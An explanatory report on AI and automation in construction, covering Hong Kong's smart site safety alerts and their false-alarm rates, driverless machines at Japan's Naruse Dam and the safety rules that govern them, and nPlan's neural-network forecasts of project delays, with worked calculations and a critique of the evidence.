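A camera on the back of a compactor can film workers behind it. Software detects a person in the video, estimates how far away they are and sounds an alarm if they are too close. The driver then has to stop, or the worker has to move away. This system can fail in several ways: dust can hide the worker, the software can mistake a person for a post, and a driver who has heard many false alarms may keep driving.

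The engineers' institution recommends different responses for different dangers. The table gives some of its examples.

| Trigger | Warning | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing helmet or other protective equipment | Message on the platform and perhaps a local reminder | Supervisor coaches the worker |
| Worker within 5 metres of a mobile machine | Flashing siren; the worker's smart watch vibrates | Worker and driver |
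| Worker within 2 metres of a mobile machine | Loud siren; photo and video record | Driver must halt the machine at once |
| Worker within 7 metres of a crane hook in use | Siren on the hook and alarm in the cab | Supervisor inspects |
| Worker under a suspended load or within 3 metres of a moving one | Siren and critical alert | Crane stops if feasible; site agent and safety officer go to the spot |
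| Wristband detects a fall or the worker calls for help | Critical alert | First aider or supervisor goes to the worker; nearby work stops |

For AI video monitoring, the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers recommends using the software for information and recommendations, and allowing only authorised safety officers to order work to stop, record a breach or start disciplinary action. A safety officer's order suits a hazard that persists, such as a scaffold without a guardrail. When a machine is about to hit someone, usually only the driver or the worker can act in time. For the most urgent dangers, the institution's guidance also allows equipment to stop a machine automatically where possible.

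An alarm may leave drivers and workers very little time to react. Suppose a compactor reverses at 1.5 metres per second, the software takes a quarter of a second to process the image (the limit the institution suggests), and the driver takes one second to react. The compactor will travel about 1.9 metres before the driver brakes. An alarm that sounds when a worker is 2 metres away is probably too late unless the worker jumps clear. An alarm at 5 metres leaves about 3.1 metres for braking, but it will also sound for many people who are in no danger. Fencing off the work area, which the Labour Department puts first among its precautions, doesn't depend on detection or reaction.

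### A missing helmet and an unsafe lift

A missing helmet is one of the easier hazards to detect by camera, because a single clear frame shows whether a person is wearing a helmet. The software may still have to determine whether the person is in a work area or a site office, but it doesn't have to track earlier events or predict later ones.

An unsafe lift is much harder to recognise. On 29 June 2026, an excavator that was lifting a metal pipe tipped over and killed a 41-year-old labourer, according to 香港中通社's *香港今年錄得61宗嚴重工業事故* (2026), a Chinese-language news agency report. The report gives no cause, but a simplified calculation shows why such an accident is difficult to predict from an image. An excavator stays upright as long as:

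load × its distance from the tipping edge < machine's weight × distance of the machine's centre of gravity from that edge

A machine that weighs 8 tonnes, with its centre of gravity 1.2 metres inside the tipping edge, has a stabilising moment of 9.6 tonne-metres. A 1.5-tonne pipe hanging 4 metres outside the edge creates an overturning moment of 6 tonne-metres, so the machine is stable. If the driver extends the arm until the pipe is 7 metres out, the overturning moment rises to 10.5 tonne-metres and the machine tips. The machine can also tip with the pipe still 4 metres out. If the ground sinks under one track and the tilt reduces the 1.2 metres to 0.7, the stabilising moment drops to 5.6 tonne-metres, which is less than the 6 tonne-metres from the pipe.

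A photograph of a safe lift could look the same as one of a lift where the ground is about to give way. Wind can also push the load farther out, and a gust may come after the software has classified the lift as safe. The danger to people also depends on where they stand. From one camera, a worker 10 metres behind a load may appear to be directly beneath it, so the software needs a second view or a distance sensor.

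A lift is therefore a clear case of multi-entity interaction. More images of lifts would help the software recognise common dangerous arrangements, but images don't contain all the information it needs. For tower cranes, the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers recommends recording the hook's position, the load's height and the direction of the crane's arm. Its list doesn't include the load's weight, the wind speed or the state of the ground. A crane may have separate instruments for weight and wind, which a contractor could connect to the alert system. Until then, the system can show that someone is too close to a lift, but not whether the crane can lift the load safely.

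The institution also recommends a second AI layer: after a small, fast model checks the video, a language model that can interpret images examines dangerous or ambiguous cases. This second model can assess the whole scene, such as a worker leaning over an unprotected edge while lifting materials. It might estimate a pipe's weight from its size, but it can't detect soft ground under a firm surface.

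### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can classify nearly every scene correctly and still produce mostly false alerts if hazards are rare. The following hypothetical numbers illustrate this.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 short video clips of people near machines, and 20 of them show a hazard. Suppose it detects 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the safe clips.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
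|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No hazard | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 9,499 of the 10,000 clips, or 95%. But only 18 of its 517 alerts are real, or about 3.5%. In general, if p is the share of clips with a hazard, d is the share of hazards that the software detects, and f is the share of safe clips that trigger an alert, then:

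share of alerts that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on p, the share of clips that show the hazard. If the same software were used to detect missing helmets, and 1,000 of the 10,000 clips showed a worker without one, it would produce 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones. Two-thirds of the alerts would then be real. A contractor who tests a system on helmets may therefore overestimate how well it will perform on rarer, more dangerous events.

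At one minute per alert, a safety officer would need more than eight and a half hours to review all 517. If a second model rejected 90% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, about 50 false alerts and 17 real ones would remain. One alert in four would then be real, and the review would take little more than an hour. However, the system would miss about one more hazard, and alerts would arrive later. If the second check took two seconds, the compactor in the earlier example would travel 3 metres in that time. A second check is therefore better suited to messages for the safety officer than to the alarm in the cab.

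The Hong Kong Institution of Engineers suggests a detection accuracy of at least 90% and a "false alarm rate" below 5% as example targets for a trial, but it doesn't define "false alarm rate". If this is the share of safe clips that trigger an alert, software could meet both targets and still produce the 499 false alerts above. If it is the share of alerts that are false, the software could raise at most about one false alert for every 18 real ones. It would then have to be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 safe clips, a limit more than 500 times as strict as under the first meaning. A contract should specify which meaning applies.

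A camera system's performance can also change as work moves from foundations to upper floors and new machines, materials and backgrounds come into view. To help the software adapt, the institution recommends tuning it every week during a trial and retraining it every month afterwards.

### Injuries in Hong Kong

The main public evidence on results is a table that the Office of The Ombudsman published in April 2025. It covers public works contracts that adopted the system, each worth more than HK$30 million and awarded between 2019 and 2023.

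| Year of award | Contracts with 4S | Sites with injuries, at any time | Sites with injuries after adoption | Sites with deaths, at any time | Sites with deaths after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 49 | 26 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 60 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 57 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 236 | 78 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The Ombudsman concluded that the system had contributed to better safety on public works. The Development Bureau, which runs the programme, credited the system with a marked decrease in accidents. Some effect is plausible. For example, the bureau describes a worker whose wristband detected an abnormal heart rate early enough for him to rest and get a check-up.

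But the table's figures of 78 and 14 can't be compared directly, because the sites had much less time to record injuries after adoption than before it. For example, a contract that began in January 2019 and adopted the system in the middle of 2023 would, by the end of that year, have had four and a half years without the system and half a year with it. If the risk stayed the same throughout, 90% of its injuries would fall in the earlier period. The absence of deaths after adoption is also weak evidence, because the 167 contracts awarded from 2021 onwards had no deaths with or without the system.

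The government also raised the penalties for safety offences in April 2023, and in July it began suspending contractors from tendering as soon as a serious incident occurred. It suspended 22 contractors that year, compared with 7 to 10 in each of the previous five years. It ordered 49 independent safety audits, up from 8 to 12 a year. Any of these measures might have reduced injuries.

More recent figures have the same problem. Linn said in August 2026 that accident rates had dropped by roughly 20% between 2023 and 2025, and attributed this largely to 4S, RTHK reported. Yet the industry had already recorded 15 fatal accidents in 2026, as many as in all of 2025. This doesn't prove that the system failed, because Hong Kong averaged only 18 fatal construction accidents a year from 2018 to 2023, and with numbers this small the annual total would often differ from the average by four or more by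 chance. Injuries of all kinds are far more common, so the 20% decline is less likely to be chance, but its cause remains uncertain.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. They reflect the combined effect of image recognition, gas detectors, locks, permits, training and stricter enforcement. They also cover only injuries and deaths, not detected hazards, false alarms or response times. Contractors who follow the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers' guidance would already record much of the missing data, including reviews of false alarms, the operator's reaction time and the time a crane takes to stop. Publishing those records would show whether alerts lead to action.

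To learn whether AI prevents injuries, the government would need to compare similar sites with and without it over the same period. That is harder now that most sites have the system, but the government could still make this comparison for new equipment. The Development Bureau added three types of device to its guidelines in July 2026, and it could introduce a device of this kind at a randomly chosen half of eligible sites first. Injuries and near misses might be common enough to compare, though deaths would be too rare.

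### Two arrangements for the safety manager

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways for a safety manager and AI to work together. In the first, the AI measures behaviour, such as how often workers enter a danger zone, and the manager makes the final decision. In the second, the manager enters observations of workers into the AI, which combines these with sensor data to identify the workers most at risk. Zhang and colleagues think human judgement is necessary in both cases because sensors alone can't assess a worker's personal traits or attitude to safety.

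The first arrangement lets workers explain an alert to a person. A rigger, who attaches loads to a crane, can say that the alert came from doing the job as instructed, and a manager who knows the site can check that explanation if the software shows what it detected and why. Workers could also benefit from the warnings themselves. A union chairman, Wong Ping, praised helmets that monitor workers' health and location in the Development Bureau's *Wider Adoption of Smart Site Safety System to Uplift Site Safety*, though the government chose whom to quote. After an excavator accident killed a truck driver, Fay Siu of the Association for the Rights of Industrial Accident Victims told the South China Morning Post that cameras and sensors could warn operators or halt machines.

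Contractors want fewer accidents and a good record with their largest client. The Development Bureau's *Score Card for Assessment of Site Safety Performance* (2023) makes their use of 4S part of their performance assessment. But a log with 40 alerts about the same crane could count against a contractor after an accident, even if most of the alerts were false. The first arrangement lets the manager record why an alert didn't need action, but this protects the contractor only if the manager actually checked the hazard.

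Regulators have good reason to want records that don't depend on a signature. The Office of The Ombudsman found that inspectors had signed safety certificates for scaffolds in advance, some with a future date. Time-stamped video would make this deception harder, though it can't prove that anyone examined the scaffold properly.

The second arrangement could find patterns across hundreds of workers that no manager would notice. A contractor could then direct training to the people who need it, and a regulator could see whether one subcontractor's workers are repeatedly at risk. But its results depend on the quality of the managers' observations. A manager who dislikes a worker may rate that worker as careless, and the AI may turn that opinion into a risk score that looks objective. Zhang and colleagues warn that workers may not trust results they can't interpret, and that experienced safety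 engineers would need a lot of time to label the training data.

Simple alert counts can also lead to the wrong worker being blamed. Suppose one worker triggers 12 alerts in 60 hours near cranes and another triggers six in 10 hours. The first worker has twice as many alerts, but the second triggers them at three times the hourly rate. Even that rate could reflect a badly planned route rather than carelessness. A worker on the resulting list may lose shifts without knowing why, so workers need a right of reply under the second arrangement at least as much as under the first.

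The recommended wristband data include heart rate, body temperature and location, linked to the worker's name and employer, so privacy matters. A supervisor needs to know that someone has collapsed, but not how that person's heart rate varied over the past month. Using the data to profile workers or infer their emotions also raises legal questions.

Equipment installed for safety can later serve other purposes. Hong Kong banned smoking on all construction sites from 17 July 2026, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Legislation on comprehensive smoking ban on construction sites takes effect today* (2026). The Labour Department suggests smart site management systems as one way to implement the ban. The ban has a strong safety reason, since it followed a deadly fire in Tai Po. But workers who expect to be reported for what a camera records may cooperate less with cameras meant to keep them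 away from cranes.

The most serious conflict is over who is to blame for accidents. The Development Bureau told the Ombudsman that some accidents on sites with 4S may be due to workers' unsafe acts. But RTHK reported that Thomas Ho, the chairman of the Construction Industry Council, said a rush to finish lay behind all 15 deaths in 2026. He said the pressure came "from the top all the way down to the foreman", although many of the jobs weren't urgent. Cameras can film workers taking shortcuts, but they usually won't record managers setting the deadlines.

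The engineers' institution recommends that the AI flag scenes as possibly dangerous and that a supervisor or safety officer check them. The machine's operator decides whether to halt it immediately, and the safety officer decides whether work must stop for longer. As in bridge inspection, the AI's role remains advisory only if people also watch the scenes it doesn't flag. The contractor must provide a safe system of work, and the government can suspend the contractor from tendering after a serious incident. An operator can also be blamed for ignoring an alarm, but that blame is hard to justify if the contractor has left the operator with nearly 28 false alarms for every real one.

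## Construction machines that run without a driver

At Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor used trucks, bulldozers and rollers with no drivers on board. The machines followed instructions from a control room and could stop without anyone braking, whereas the cameras on Hong Kong's sites warn a driver, who then has to brake.

The Naruse Dam stands in a mountain village in Akita Prefecture and is designed to control floods, supply water and generate electricity. It is 114.5 metres high and 755 metres long and has a volume of 4.85 million cubic metres, according to 建設業部会's *成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* (2023), a report of a site visit. Its main material is cemented sand and gravel (CSG). Japan's infrastructure ministry, MLIT, commissioned it from a joint venture of Kajima, Maeda and Takenaka Civil Engineering.

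### The machines and their controllers

Kajima calls its system A4CSEL, pronounced "quad accel". The company began research in 2009 with rollers and moved on to bulldozers and trucks, an engineer wrote in the newsletter of the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture. Automated work on the dam started in July 2020. Kajima added satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer to ordinary machines, according to the joint venture's *A4CSEL*.

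A conveyor brought the CSG about 800 metres from the plant to the dam. Automated trucks carried it to the right spot, 21-tonne bulldozers spread it in a layer, and 11-tonne rollers compacted it. The trucks were the last machines to be automated. Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), a summary the company wrote for an industry award, says they completed an automated chain from making the material to compacting it.

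Three people controlled 14 machines day and night from a Kajima test site 400 kilometres away, according to MLIT's *本年度の取り組みについて*, slides from the 2024 financial year. Each person handled between four and five machines on average. Kajima says one person can control at most seven if they are all trucks. The joint venture had planned to run 23 machines at once, according to an early newsletter.

These ratios overstate the saving in labour because they count only the controllers. The deputy manager who introduced the system at Naruse arrived with a team of 15. Some staff planned the work, some looked after the bulldozers, and at least one maintained the radio links and satellite positioning. A fair comparison would divide the volume placed by the hours all staff worked, and set the result against the same figure for a similar dam built with drivers.

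The machines finished their part of the job, the CSG work, in 2024. In 2025 the joint venture was dismantling the plant and expected to place the last of the concrete that season. The 4.85 million cubic metres is the volume of the whole dam, and driverless machines placed only part of it. After the first season, the bulldozer engineer wrote that winter improvements would let the machines cover more of the dam, so people were still driving on part of it.

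### From the plan to the next layer

Staff in planning and control tell each machine what to do, and when one finishes, they give the next instruction to another, as one of them explained in the newsletter.

A driverless machine must measure its position accurately. For example, a roller with a drum 2 metres wide can compact a block 18 metres wide and 60 metres long in ten lanes, with neighbouring lanes overlapping by 0.2 metres. Six passes per lane at 1 metre per second take an hour in total, plus the time for changing lanes. If the roller is 0.3 metres out of position on one lane, it loses the overlap on one side and may leave a strip 0.1 metres wide uncompacted.

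To stay on its lane, the roller needs only conventional control. A typical controller measures how far the machine is from the line, e, and the angle between its heading and the line, θ, and steers back by:

steering angle = a × e + b × θ

If a is 10 degrees per metre and b is 0.5, a roller that is 0.2 metres too far left and points 2 degrees too far left will steer 3 degrees to the right. The roller repeats this calculation many times a second.

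A bulldozer is harder to automate because each push changes the shape of the heap for the next one. Kajima's engineers first measured how skilled operators spread the material and reproduced their movements. Later they could use a computer to calculate a good way to spread it.

Next, the system has to check the result. MLIT's *自動施工の取組について* (2026) describes this check for an automated roller on a road embankment in western Japan. The software confirms that satellite positioning is precise enough, starts the roller, and manages the number of lanes and passes at a set speed. A completed count shows that the roller has made the programmed passes, but engineers test the material to determine whether the ground is dense enough.

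The last part of the loop is stopping. At Naruse, the machines shared their positions to avoid one another, and sensors scanned for people and obstacles. According to the joint venture, a machine can stop and then restart automatically after assessing its path. Restarting needs as much attention as stopping, because a worker crouched behind a heap may be out of the scanner's view.

### How much of this is AI

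Much of the loop needs no machine learning. A rule can stop a truck whenever a laser scanner detects an object within a set distance, whatever the object is. Construction associations told a labour ministry panel that autonomous machines in Japan mostly follow programs, and that some excavators replay a movement a person has taught them (MHLW, *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ*, interim report, 2026).

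Kajima's use of operators' data is closer to machine learning, but engineers can also study such data and write fixed settings by hand. The clearest mention of AI is the joint venture's statement that the management system linking the machines incorporates AI technology. That could mean a trained model or a conventional program that searches for a good schedule.

So the dam is strong evidence that people can hand over driving to machines, but weaker evidence about AI. A machine that follows fixed rules still has decision authority if it moves 20 tonnes of steel without human approval.

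### A site that resembles a factory

茂木, 山口 and 油田 (2023) argue in *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察* that construction is harder to automate than manufacturing because sites differ, conditions change daily with the weather, and the product is so large. Kajima responded at Naruse by making the site more like a factory, a phrase the company itself uses.

The type of dam made automation easier. According to the joint venture, CSG needs little sorting or washing, which simplifies the plant and suits fast work with ordinary machines. MLIT's *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a casebook on dam work, adds that large dams involve many repeated steps and have wide working yards. The machines have also just built the surface of each new layer, so its position is known.

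Kajima simplified the work further. The conveyor replaced 800 metres of haul road, and the trucks drove mostly in reverse, which shortened their trips. Automated placing stopped for the winter, when parts of the site can be under nearly 3 metres of snow. People stayed out of the machines' area, so the software rarely had to predict what a pedestrian would do.

The remaining problem was coordination. Suppose seven trucks each take seven minutes for a round trip, so that a load arrives every minute. If the bulldozer needs 75 seconds to spread a load, it can spread only 48 of the 60 loads that arrive each hour, and the trucks soon queue. An engineer wrote in the newsletter that poor spreading holds up all the machines behind the bulldozer. Kajima therefore timed the loading according to how much material was on the conveyors and in the hopper.

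In the terms of the first section, the system handled a good deal of coordinative complexity, while the site removed most of the dynamic complexity. People were responsible for handling a large boulder, a stranger on the dam or a snowstorm. Naruse therefore shows that automation fits this task. To show that the system can adapt, Kajima would have to change the material or the layout and count how often people had to step in.

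### Less regular ground

MLIT counted nine of its own projects with automated machines in the 2025 financial year, up from four the year before. Many of the new projects were not dams, and on these sites the contractors automated only one or two steps.

| Project | What the machine does alone | What people still drive |
|---|---|---|
| Road embankment, western Japan | Roller compacts a stretch 150 metres long | Trucks and bulldozer |
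| River channel, Kochi | Tracked truck hauls soil up to 380 metres | Excavators that load the truck and level the soil |
| Beach, Sea of Japan coast | Tracked truck hauls and tips material | Excavator, by remote control |
| Ishioka water tunnel, near Tokyo | Excavator loads mud from a pit | Trucks that take the mud away |

On the beach, one operator loaded the truck with a remotely controlled excavator and then sent the truck to tip its load. This method accounted for about 1,580 of the project's 15,800 cubic metres. It fell slightly short of its target of 200 cubic metres a day and took about 1.5 times as long as usual, although the operator got used to it within about a week.

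Slower work can still save labour. If a job normally takes two operators an hour, one operator who takes an hour and a half uses 25% less labour. This figure leaves out the work of setting up the radio network and the machines, which is a large omission on a job this small. The operator also benefited from sitting in a heated room while winter waves threatened the beach.

The automated excavator at the tunnel works at a pit on the surface. It does not dig the ground ahead of the tunnelling machine, which is among the least predictable conditions in civil engineering. It handles the spoil after the tunnelling machine has cut it and a plant has treated it, repeating the same movement for each truck. An operator can switch it to remote control. Steering the tunnelling machine through a change from clay to rock would be a very different test of automation.

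Autonomous excavators are generally less developed than other autonomous construction machines. The equipment makers' association told the labour ministry's panel that autonomous trucks and rollers were already on sale, while autonomous excavators were still in trials and research. A roller follows lanes across a surface, but an excavator changes the ground with every scoop and may hit a pipe or a boulder.

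In June 2026 the Swiss firm KIBAG became the first company to put an autonomous excavator from Develon and Gravis Robotics to practical use, according to Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving*. MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* (2026) confirms that it worked on a live site. This shows that the machine can do the job on at least one site, but another contractor would most need to know how much it dug per hour and how many times a person had to intervene.

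Where the ground is both irregular and dangerous, contractors still tend to have a person operate the machine remotely. Kobelco tested this on a debris-covered site near Kyiv, as reported in The Construction Index's *Kobelco tests remote excavation system in Ukraine* (2026).

Planning is also becoming more automatic. MLIT's 2026 slides describe the current state of the art as several machines working together on dams, with people assigning the tasks. Another dam project, Shin-Maruyama, is unusually difficult because the new dam partly overlaps an old one. In one trial there, several machines followed an automatically generated plan without stopping or falling behind, according to MLIT's award sheet, *令和２年度 新丸山ダム本体建設第１期工事*. A short trial without a stoppage doesn't show what the planner would do if a machine broke down or the rain came early.

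### Keeping people out

Japan's safety rules rely heavily on separating people from automated machines. MLIT's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024) divides a site into three kinds of area. Automated machines work in an unmanned area. A restricted area surrounds it and is wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly, unless a strong barrier or the terrain would stop the machine. People and ordinary machines work outside the restricted area. A truck with a driver may enter a transfer zone on the boundary to load or unload, but the driver must stay in the cab.

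The width of the restricted area depends on how quickly a machine can stop. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to react and brakes at a rate a, it will cover:

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

If a truck travelling at 5 metres per second loses its radio link, reacts in one second and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after about 11 metres. If it had to wait six seconds for someone in a control room to notice and press a button, it would travel about 36 metres. The rules therefore require a machine to stop automatically when it loses contact with the control system. After the link returns, someone must check that the surroundings are safe before the machine moves again.

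The rules also require each machine to have an emergency stop, and recommend more than one way of triggering it. But they call it only "desirable" to watch the unmanned area and to consider whether a machine needs sensors to detect people. A contractor could therefore in principle comply with a fence, an emergency stop and no cameras.

Safety then depends heavily on the barrier that keeps people out. MHLW's panel estimates the chance that someone enters from how likely people are to try and how reliably the barrier stops them. If one person a decade tries to enter a remote dam site and the barrier stops 99% of attempts, someone gets in once in a thousand years on average. On an urban site where ten people a year try, the same barrier lets someone in once every ten years on average. The panel would allow a contractor to rely on the barrier alone only if it were highly reliable and an outside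 body had assessed it.

MLIT found no serious accidents in its trial projects in the 2024 and 2025 financial years. This is encouraging, but there were at most 13 projects, some of them small, and few people were near the machines. Without the number of hours worked, nobody can calculate an accident rate to compare with the rate on ordinary sites.

### Taking over from a machine

How long a person has to take over depends on the mode. In autonomous mode, as defined by a panel of Japan's labour ministry (MHLW), people only start the machine, watch it and stop it in an emergency. A truck should stop before anyone takes the controls, so the person can take minutes to work out what is wrong, though production is lost in the meantime. The rules of Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT) set no minimum takeover time in seconds.

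Remote driving has no such pause. The panel counts a machine as remotely driven when the operator keeps control throughout and can intervene at once, even if the machine performs some movements alone. One person may therefore drive only one machine at a time. Switching between the modes requires a deliberate action while the machine is in a safe state, and the machine must visibly show which mode it is in.

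When something goes wrong and a supervisor of several machines has to drive one, that machine needs their full attention, so the panel says the others must either stop or pass to someone else. With 14 machines and three controllers, as at Naruse, one takeover would leave two people with 13 machines, or six or seven each. A controller working alone with seven trucks would have to stop six of them to drive the seventh. How many machines one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the machines need help, and a staffing plan based on a night with few problems may provide too few people when more machines need it.

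A supervisor 400 kilometres away also has to rely on sensors to notice trouble, because they can't feel the ground soften under a wheel as a driver can. A contractors' federation told the panel that driverless work feels different from ordinary driving in many ways, and that qualified operators who understand the whole system should run it.

### Who answers for the machines

Under MLIT's rules, the construction company is primarily responsible for the site. It decides whether automated machines are suitable, assesses the risks and writes the plan, which covers the areas, the sequence of work, the machines, training and emergencies. It must also appoint the people who operate and inspect the machines. Makers must reduce the risks of their machines and explain those that remain, and sellers must pass this information on. A revision in March 2025 made clear that both the people running the site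 and the machine's designers must assess risk, according to MLIT's *来年度の取り組み方針について*.

These rules are guidance, and contractors may substitute other measures that reduce the risk equally well. The binding law is the Industrial Safety and Health Act, which predates the technology. It sets no safety duties or skill requirements specifically for remote or AI-driven machines, according to the government's reform plan, quoted in MLIT's *「機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会」について*. MHLW's panel expects new duties to fall on employers and, depending on the measure, on those who use, supply or lend the machines or coordinate the site, but it has left the details to later work on each type of machine. The contractors' federation told the panel that responsibility for damage from an unexpected movement remains unclear.

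At Naruse, the joint venture's staff proposed and set the plan, and the machines drove themselves within it. Sensors and controllers monitored the work for faults, and either could stop it. As the contractor, the joint venture was responsible for the site. Kajima was responsible for the machines' behaviour and could change it because it had also developed the system.

Regional firms have begun to use automated machines on projects run by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT), and Komatsu and the software company TIER IV plan to bring driverless trucks to quarries and construction sites in 2027, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems* (2026). A small firm that rents such a truck would be responsible for it on site. But it probably couldn't inspect the software, and MLIT's rules forbid it to weaken the maker's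 protections without the maker's permission. The firm could control where the truck works, who can get near it and when it stops, but would have very little control over how it drives.

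## Forecasting the cost and duration of large projects

At Naruse Dam, a bulldozer that took a few seconds too long over each load could hold up every truck behind it. Delays on a large project spread in a similar way, but over months and between firms. For example, a late drawing might delay the steelwork past the only weekend when the railway can close.

nPlan, a British technology company, forecasts such delays from the records of past projects. According to its chief executive, Dev Amratia, in *AI-First Project Controls*, the average project takes 43% longer than planned. Its best-known customer is Network Rail, which owns and operates Britain's railway infrastructure. Network Rail (2020) announced that it had tried the software on two projects worth more than £3 billion together. It planned to extend the software to 40 projects and then, by the middle of 2021, to all of them.

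### From a schedule to a range of dates

A project schedule is a network of activities. Each activity has a planned duration, and links show which activities must finish before others can start.

Suppose a contractor is building a footbridge over a railway. Its crew builds the foundations while a factory makes the steel span, and the plan allows 10 weeks for each. Lifting the span and fitting it out take 5 more weeks and can't start until both are ready, so the planned total is 15 weeks. The foundations and the span each have an 80% chance of being ready on time. Late foundations take 14 weeks and a late span takes 16. If the two activities are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each of the four possible outcomes.

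| Foundations | Steel span | Probability | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 15 weeks |
| Late | On time | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 19 weeks |
| On time | Late | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 21 weeks |
| Late | Late | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 21 weeks |

The bridge has only a 64% chance of being finished on time, although each activity looks fairly likely to finish on time by itself. An owner who wants to be 80% confident of meeting the deadline has to allow 19 weeks.

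A real schedule can have tens of thousands of activities, too many to list every combination of durations. Software instead picks a duration for each activity at random, according to that activity's probabilities, and follows the links between activities to find the finish date. Repeating this thousands of times is called Monte Carlo simulation. In 10,000 runs of the footbridge schedule, about 6,400 would finish in 15 weeks.

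The activities may not be independent. If a late design approval would delay both the foundations and the span, they will tend to be late together, and the chance that both are on time could be as high as 80%. Along a chain of activities, a shared cause makes the finish date less certain, because delays add up instead of cancelling out. nPlan's *Model Performance 101* (2023) describes the simulation but doesn't explain how the simulation handles shared causes.

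### Where the probabilities come from

In a conventional risk analysis, experts choose a range of durations for each activity. nPlan instead trains a neural network to compare what planners expected with what happened, activity by activity. According to nPlan, the network uses more than 160 features of each activity in a new schedule, including the spare time around it and its working calendar.

Zachares, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2022), in *On Forecasting Project Activity Durations with Neural Networks*, a paper that nPlan supported, sorted possible durations into bands and had the network estimate which band an activity would fall into. This worked far better than predicting a single number. A likely reason is that 52.3% of the 5.7 million activities in nPlan's database had finished exactly on time, while others ran late by varying amounts. A single prediction tends to fall between the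 two groups, where few activities finish. (Some of the punctuality may come from planners who enter the planned date as the actual one.)

Cost forecasts often begin with whole projects rather than individual activities. Reference class forecasting looks at how far similar projects overran and adjusts the new estimate to match. For British rail schemes, the Department for Transport's guidance adds 56% to the estimated cost at an early stage, 33% at a middle stage and 30% at a late one, according to nPlan's comparison of forecasting methods. An early estimate of £400 million becomes £624 million. This method works before anyone has written a schedule, but it can't show which activity will cause the overrun.

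A forecast of time also helps to forecast cost. The footbridge takes 16.84 weeks on average, or 1.84 more than planned. If the site costs £50,000 a week to run, the expected cost of delay is £92,000.

### How accurate the forecasts are

In its 2023 tests, nPlan trained the network on 70% of its projects and forecast the other 30%, then repeated this with different random splits. It compared the results with two standard distributions, PERT and log-normal.

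| Method | Average error per activity, in working hours | Score for the whole range, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| PERT | 1,514 | 704 |
| Log-normal | 237 | 105 |
| nPlan | 106 | 64 |

The last column is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. If F(t) is the forecast probability that the work has finished by time t, and A(t) is 0 before the actual finish and 1 afterwards, then:

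score = ∫ (F(t) − A(t))² dt

If the footbridge takes 19 weeks, the forecast above scores 4 × 0.64² + 2 × (0.80 − 1)², or about 1.7 weeks. A planner who was certain of 15 weeks would score 4 weeks.

nPlan did much better than its rivals, but they were weak. Each applied one fixed distribution to every activity, whereas a planner knows that tunnelling is riskier than fitting handrails. A harder test would compare nPlan with experienced planners working on the same schedules, and no such comparison appears to be public.

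For whole projects, nPlan divides the forecast duration by the actual one and reports a median of 1.14 and a tenth percentile of 1.02. On that definition, roughly nine in ten forecasts were too long. The same ratio for PERT is about 2, yet PERT identified none of the activities that were delayed by more than half, which is strange for a method that forecasts such long durations. nPlan may have inverted the ratio, in which case its own forecasts were too short. In both cases, nPlan's forecasts erred mostly in one direction.

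The network identified 47.9% of the projects that ran more than 30% late. nPlan counts a delay as identified if the forecast gave it a probability above 30%, but doesn't report how many punctual projects received the same warning. nPlan concludes that about half of the delays were "potentially still preventable". That doesn't follow, because a contractor may foresee a slow planning decision and be unable to speed it up.

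More recent figures on nPlan's website also cover false alarms. The company says it predicted more than 85% of delays of over a month, and that nine in ten of the delays it predicted came true. It doesn't say how far ahead it made the predictions, though a forecast made a week before a deadline is much less useful than one made a year before. Delays to different activities are also linked, so if late foundations push 200 later activities back by more than a month, one good prediction about the foundations can count as 201 successes.

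These tests also provide little evidence of how well the network adapts to new conditions, because a random split lets it learn from projects that ran later than the ones it has to forecast. To measure this, nPlan could train it only on projects that finished before a certain year and test it on those that started afterwards.

### Why a live forecast is hard to check

nPlan also publishes forecasts of major projects that are still under way, using schedules that it reconstructs from public documents. This is good practice, since outsiders can compare the forecasts with what happens. But they may wait a long time. nPlan gives the Chapelcross data centre campus in Scotland a 32% chance of meeting its planned finish date, which is in March 2035.

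Even then, one result will prove little, because a 32% chance is compatible with success or failure. Checking the probability requires many forecasts, to see whether projects meet about a third of the dates given a 32% chance. Large projects differ so much that it is hard to assemble a fair group. The Darlington nuclear project in Ontario has reached nine of its dates so far. nPlan's forecast was closer than the plan to the actual date for six of them, but guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

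People act on forecasts, and this can change the outcome. nPlan expects Darlington's first small reactor to start operating in August 2032, 840 days later than the owner's working plan, and lists six decisions that could recover 283 days. If the owner takes all six and the reactor starts in November 2031, the original forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. A forecast can also contribute to a delay if a contractor sees that the owner expects one and moves its best crew elsewhere.

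The tests on completed projects avoid this problem because the project teams never saw the forecasts. For the same reason, these tests can measure how accurate the forecasts are but not whether they help a team finish sooner. An owner with many similar projects could test that by giving forecasts to a random half of the teams and comparing the results.

### Savings reported on British railways

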